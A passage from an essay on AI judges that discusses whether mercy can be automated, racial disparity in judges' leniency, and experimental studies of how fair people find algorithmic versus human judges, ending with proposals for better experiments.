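Criminal courts are less simple, because in most countries the state punishes on everyone's behalf. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, whose view Perry discusses, argues that judges have a duty to impose just sentences and cannot waive that duty the way a creditor can waive a debt. A head of state might be able to waive punishment on the public's behalf. If Murphy is right, an AI judge's inability to be merciful is not a defect, because human judges shouldn't be merciful either. A country could let AI judges pass just and equitable sentences and leave mercy to an elected president or a pardons board.

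Kant's position is too severe for most people, who would not want a legal system in which nobody may ever relent. Henderson thinks that giving an elected representative the power to lessen any sentence commits a whole nation to mercy. If so, the argument from humane justice supports keeping a human somewhere in the system, but not necessarily as the judge. Presidents pardon few people, however, and Jones waited 16 years, whereas the burglar's judge could act immediately.

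### Who receives the leniency

Leniency that depends on a judge's feelings may also go to some groups more than others. This is hard to measure because black and white defendants may differ in ways that court records miss. David Abrams, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan avoided much of this problem in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (2012) by studying felony cases in Cook County, Illinois. The court there assigned cases to judges at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If race made no difference to any of the judges, the gap between the shares of black and white defendants each judge sent to prison should have varied only by chance.

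On average, the judges imprisoned 51% of black defendants and 38% of white ones, a gap of 13 percentage points. The gap was 18 points wider for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. If those two judges were equally far from the average, their gaps were about 22 and 4 points. The gaps varied significantly more between judges than they did in the researchers' simulations of chance alone. The researchers found no such variation in sentence length.

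The average gap does not prove discrimination, because the two groups may have faced different charges. The differences in the gap between judges are harder to explain away and suggest that race affected how at least some judges decided. The study did not measure mercy, and it cannot show whether a judge with a wide gap was unusually kind to white defendants or unusually hard on black ones. But sparing someone prison is one of the main ways a judge can be lenient, so we would expect unequal mercy to appear in decisions about prison.

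Tasioulas replies to complaints about inconsistency that judges can be free to depart from rules and still be consistent. If there are good reasons for leniency and judges respond to them reliably, they will treat similar offenders similarly. This argument defends equity and the sort of mercy that responds to reasons. It supports leniency that no reason requires less well, because nothing explains why the burglar gets a year off his sentence and another man who also has a small son does not.

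An inductive algorithm trained on the Cook County decisions would not solve the problem by itself, because it might learn to grant mercy more often to white defendants. Developers could detect this bias with the paired tests that Volokh describes and then correct it. But the more evenly the program distributed leniency, the more that leniency would resemble a rule. An offender who knew that everyone in his position received a year off their sentence would regard the reduction as his right.

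So Henderson and Brennan-Marquez may be correct that one part of mercy resists automation, namely the freedom to spare one person and not another whose case is the same. A private creditor may do that with her own money, but a court that does it owes an explanation to the offender it didn't spare, and it has none to give because the two cases are the same.

### What it means to the person spared

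Suppose an AI judge gives the burglar three years instead of four because of his son. Whether this is mercy depends partly on how the system works. A program that subtracts twelve months for every offender with a young child is not trying to spare anyone. A language model might come closer if it settled on four years, considered how that sentence would affect the boy, and reduced it for his sake. It would not need to feel anything, at least on Seneca's view, since his wise man helps people "with unruffled mind". But Seneca also describes mercy as holding back from vengeance, and neither a machine with no wish for vengeance nor a judge who has never been angry with a defendant has anything to hold back.

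The burglar may not care about any of this, because he goes home on the same day either way. When Calais surrendered to Edward III of England, the king ordered the execution of six leading citizens, then spared them because his wife begged him to. According to Perry, he felt nothing for the men and wanted to please her. They probably would not have objected to his motives.

Some offenders might prefer not to depend on mercy. Seneca writes that a man who owes his life to another has lost it, and Perry observes that people who need a pardon have to humble themselves and beg. Jones's lawyer appealed to justice when she said that her client had "more than paid her debt to society". It would have been better for Jones if a court had told her that her sentence was wrong than if it had shown her kindness.

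The burglar's position is different, because he knows that he deserved the fourth year. If a person who could fairly have imposed it decided not to, he may take that as a sign that somebody still thinks well of him, and he may try to live up to it. If a machine took a year off his sentence, he would be glad, but he might not feel forgiven. A human judge who reduced the sentence by following the guidelines would not make him feel forgiven either. The householder whose home he broke into is best placed to do that, and an AI judge could let her speak before it passed sentence.

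## What experiments on public attitudes can show

Sumption predicted that losing parties would accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine, and researchers can test this at least in part. Several have asked large numbers of people how fair or acceptable they would find an AI judge, though the answers directly measure only perceived legitimacy.

### A gap in perceived fairness

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia 2021) reports two experiments on how fair Americans think AI judges are. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case in every version. In one, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In another, he is denied bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he gets fifteen years, the maximum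 sentence for manslaughter, after he robs a bank and waves a gun at a teller, who dies of a heart attack.

Chen and colleagues also varied three other things at random:

- The judge was either a human or an algorithm. Participants read that whichever it was did the job very competently.
- John either had a hearing or did not. Before the algorithm, a hearing meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words, so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions.
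- The decision was either interpretable or not. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. Otherwise the reasoning was too complex to describe in simple terms.

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. The published results imply these averages for each case:

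| Case | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 |

The kind of case mattered more than whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. People thought an algorithm that imposed fifteen years in prison was fairer than a human who refused a refund, perhaps because the refund case went to private arbitration.

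Chen and colleagues were surprised to find no reliable sign that the gap was wider for sentencing, where the stakes are higher and the judge must make a moral assessment. But their experiment could easily have missed a difference, because its margin of error allows for a sentencing gap anywhere from 0.25 points narrower to 0.65 points wider than the gap for refunds. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim in Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* that people's aversion to algorithms is stronger where symbolic values are involved.

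The second experiment, in March 2021, tested only the bail case, with 5,086 participants. The gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.30, and neither effect differed reliably between human and algorithm. So participants saw some value in a hearing even when a machine made the decision.

People rated an algorithm that provided both a hearing and an interpretable decision about as fair as a human who provided neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". This comparison favours the algorithm, because the tenant with the broken boiler would normally get a hearing from a human judge. When both judges held a hearing, people rated the human about 0.65 points fairer. An AI judge could then gain on the human only by being more interpretable, which on these figures would close about half of that gap.

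### What people believe about the judge

Although participants read that both kinds of judge were very competent, they expected the algorithm to be right less often. The experiment was therefore not a clean equal-accuracy test. Chen and colleagues tried to separate people's reasons with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular belief. For the bail case, it gave these results:

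| Belief about the decision | Share of the gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| How often the judge is correct | 29.3% |
| Whether the judge considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| Whether the judge understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John felt he could put his arguments | 2.0% |

If people had thought the two judges equally accurate, the gap would have shrunk from about 0.59 points to 0.42. If they had also thought them equally thorough, it would have shrunk by more than half. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap depends more on "hard" factors like these than on the human qualities people usually mention, and that it could disappear, or even reverse, as machines prove accurate.

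That may be right, but the method works only if nothing else influences both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers controlled for people's trust in legal authorities but not for their feelings about machines. Someone who dislikes having an algorithm in court may give it low marks for accuracy, thoroughness and fairness alike, and the researchers would then mistake that dislike for a belief about accuracy. The "hard" factors are also ambiguous. The tenant may want a judge to read all her messages because that leads to better decisions, or because she thinks she is owed that much attention.

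### An AI that can empathise

Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez!*, tested whether two capacities, consistency and empathy, affect how acceptable people find an AI judge. Between 2021 and 2023, 793 students at the universities of Zurich and Lucerne read about an AI that decides, without human involvement, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The AI either always reached the same decision on the same facts or did not, and it either could empathise with the accused and the victim, in a way that influenced its decision, or could not. The students rated how acceptable it was to let the AI decide on a scale from 1 to 5.

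Consistency raised acceptance by 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large among students who cared a lot about their relations with other people as among those who cared less. The students who cared more were also less willing to accept an AI judge in general.

These results count against the idea that people object only because the judge isn't human. The AI was non-human in every version, yet giving it a capacity made it more acceptable. But Schenk included no human judge for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the objection would remain if the AI had every capacity people wanted.

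The experiment also doesn't show why the students wanted empathy. In the story, empathy affected the decision, so they may have thought that a judge who understands people's motives convicts fewer innocent people. To test for a process value, a researcher would have to describe an AI that empathised but reached the same decisions as one that didn't. Most of the students also saw all four versions one after another, so they could easily have guessed what was being tested.

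### People who prefer the machine

Not every study finds a preference for humans. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports an experiment that varied whether a human or an algorithm was more accurate, faster or cheaper, and whether the decision used private personal information. People often chose the algorithm, especially when it offered some advantage over the human. Relative costs and benefits influenced them more than relative accuracy. People also tended to stay with the kind of decision-maker they were first assigned.

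This suggests that many people would not insist on a human decision regardless of the trade-offs. But the abstract refers to "consumer preferences", and people may reasonably care less about whether a human sets a price than about whether a human decides to send them to prison.

Delay might have a similar effect in court. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, Sir Geoffrey Vos suggested that people might come to prefer machine justice because it would be far quicker and cheaper than a human judge. He said this while the UK had a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, makes the same point about human systems that treat people perfunctorily or keep them waiting for years. An applicant who chooses a machine's decision next week over a human's in two years has shown that she dislikes waiting, but not that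 she would choose the machine if both decisions would come next week.

### Evidence from closer to the courtroom

The people in these experiments were imagining somebody else's case. Offenders have been through the courts themselves, and Mandeep Dhami reports that they would accept more errors to have a human judge. That is the trade-off that matters most, but the report is one researcher's impression, not a survey, and the offenders had presumably never appeared before an AI. They may also have tolerated errors out of self-interest, since a guilty defendant has little to gain from an accurate judge and may prefer one who makes mistakes if some of them are acquittals.

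The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in civil, family and administrative justice, confirms that better evidence is scarce. Most studies of attitudes use hypothetical scenarios, and hardly any track how trust or perceived legitimacy changes after a court starts to use AI. The experiments by Chen and colleagues also predate ChatGPT, so their participants were picturing a statistical program rather than a system that could discuss a case with the parties.

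Some of the review's figures suggest that people can object to AI even when a human decides. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* reports that 58% of participants agreed that a tribunal's process was fair when it used no AI, but only 22% did when AI summarised the case papers. The share who strongly agreed that the process let the judge make an informed decision fell from 33% to 7.5%. As in most such studies, the participants were probably responding to descriptions of hearings.

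Since the judge was human in both versions, these people were not objecting to the absence of a human. They may have doubted that the judge had read the papers. If so, they wanted attention to the case, and a useful follow-up would test whether they would give an AI judge any credit for reading every page.

### Whether attitudes can create legitimacy

Some people might think these results settle the matter because a court is legitimate if people accept it. This view makes some practical sense. Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so Chen and colleagues warn that AI judges might reduce obedience. A court that nobody obeyed could not settle disputes, and its right to settle them would be worth little. But a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale does not suggest mass disobedience, and neither of their experiments measured whether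 anyone would defy an order.

Perceived fairness is also too easy to manufacture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI court could hold long hearings that never changed the result and give soothing but false explanations. If people's beliefs created legitimacy, deceiving the tenant could give such a court the right to evict her.

Honest explanations carry a milder version of this risk. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how an AI works makes people more trusting of an unfavourable AI-assisted ruling and less inclined to appeal. This saves everyone trouble when the ruling is right, but the explanation may also dissuade the tenant from appealing a wrong ruling, which is her only remedy.

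People's attitudes can also be unjust. Suppose a survey in 1920 had found that people thought trials before women judges half a point less fair than trials before men. We would not conclude that women lacked the authority to judge, or even that governments should have waited for opinion to change. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because excluding women from the bench wronged them, while excluding a machine probably doesn't wrong the machine. A government therefore has more reason to give way to the public's dislike of AI judges. But that dislike is a preference, and the tenant could not infer from it alone that an AI had no right to decide her case.

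Chen and colleagues sensibly treat the gap as a reason to employ human judges, but not a decisive one. A parliament could weigh it against shorter queues and fewer errors, as it would any other widespread dissatisfaction.

### A real value, a mistaken belief or a habit

Even if attitudes do not create legitimacy, they could still be evidence of a process value, as they are for the value of being heard. But before relying on the feeling that a human should judge, we would want to know that it did not come from a mistaken belief about accuracy or from a lack of familiarity with machines. These explanations make different predictions:

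| What the gap reflects | Identical treatment, labelled "human" or "AI" | More experience of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that AI decides less well | The label matters until people accept that AI is as accurate | The gap closes if the AI does well and widens if it does badly |
| A real value in human judging | The label matters even when people accept that AI is as accurate | The gap mostly remains |
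| Habit | The label matters at first, whatever people believe about accuracy | The gap fades, even if the AI does no better than before |

Researchers have tested the effect of labels more than anything else, and labels do affect people's judgments. In the bail case, the human judge and the algorithm had the same evidence and reached the same decision, but people still thought the algorithm was less fair. Outside the courts, people have judged identical risk assessments of borrowers less fair when they thought a statistical model had produced them. Similarly, readers have found less empathy in replies labelled as coming from an AI.

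All three explanations predict this reaction, so it need not be a prejudice, even though only the name differed. A widow who treasures a letter of condolence from an old friend will value it less if she learns that the friend's secretary wrote it, although every word is the same. She isn't mistaken, because she cared who had written to her. To show that the tenant is mistaken, we would first have to show that it doesn't matter who judges her, which is the point in dispute.

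A more informative test would convince people that the AI was as accurate as the human and then check whether the label still mattered. The mediation analysis is the closest to this so far. It estimates that a gap of 0.42 points would remain, which is equally consistent with human judging having real value and with habit.

The evidence on how experience with AI affects attitudes is more limited. In Schenk's study, students who were more interested in technology and knew more about AI were somewhat more willing to accept an AI judge, but they may already have liked machines. The Nuffield Foundation's review describes a study in which the legal designer Margaret Hagan asked 15 American adults to use Google's chatbot Bard to respond to a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6 after a single session. They did not notice its errors, which included invented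 cases and referrals to organisations that could not help them.

Trust can therefore rise with use even when the system doesn't deserve it, which fits an explanation based on habit better than one based on beliefs about quality. But the study involved very few people, and they were using a chatbot for help, not submitting to its decision. Other kinds of exposure could reduce trust. In June 2026, *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* in The Irish Times covered a study which found that AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". A litigant who read that might reasonably trust them less.

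*Worse Than Human?* found that people tended to stay with the kind of decision-maker they were first assigned, which also supports habit as an explanation. If people tend to prefer whichever kind they start with, part of the present preference for human judges may exist only because every court already has them. People would likewise tend to prefer AI judges once those were established, so a later generation's contentment with them would be no better as evidence than people's unease today.

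For the same reason, waiting to see whether the gap fades would not settle whether human judging has a value of its own. The gap could fade because people got used to losing something valuable. Someone who grew up under constant surveillance may not miss privacy, but that doesn't show privacy is worthless. A lasting gap wouldn't prove the value is real either, since prejudices can last for centuries.

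Better experiments could still narrow the possibilities. A study of judges' views, reported in Law Gazette, notes that attitudes to AI depend on familiarity and on what current systems can do, and that both are likely to change. It proposes a randomised trial comparing judges who have AI tools with judges who do not. The trial would measure litigants' satisfaction and sense of fairness, as well as how many cases the courts get through.

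A court could go further with small money claims if both sides agreed. It could randomly assign claims to a human or an AI judge, tell people how often each kind had been overturned on appeal, and later ask winners and losers whether they had been treated fairly. It could then ask those with a second claim which judge they wanted, and what extra fee or delay they would accept to get their choice. If people whose first claim was decided by an AI believed it was as accurate as a human judge but would still wait three months for a human, it would be much harder to attribute their preference to ignorance or habit.
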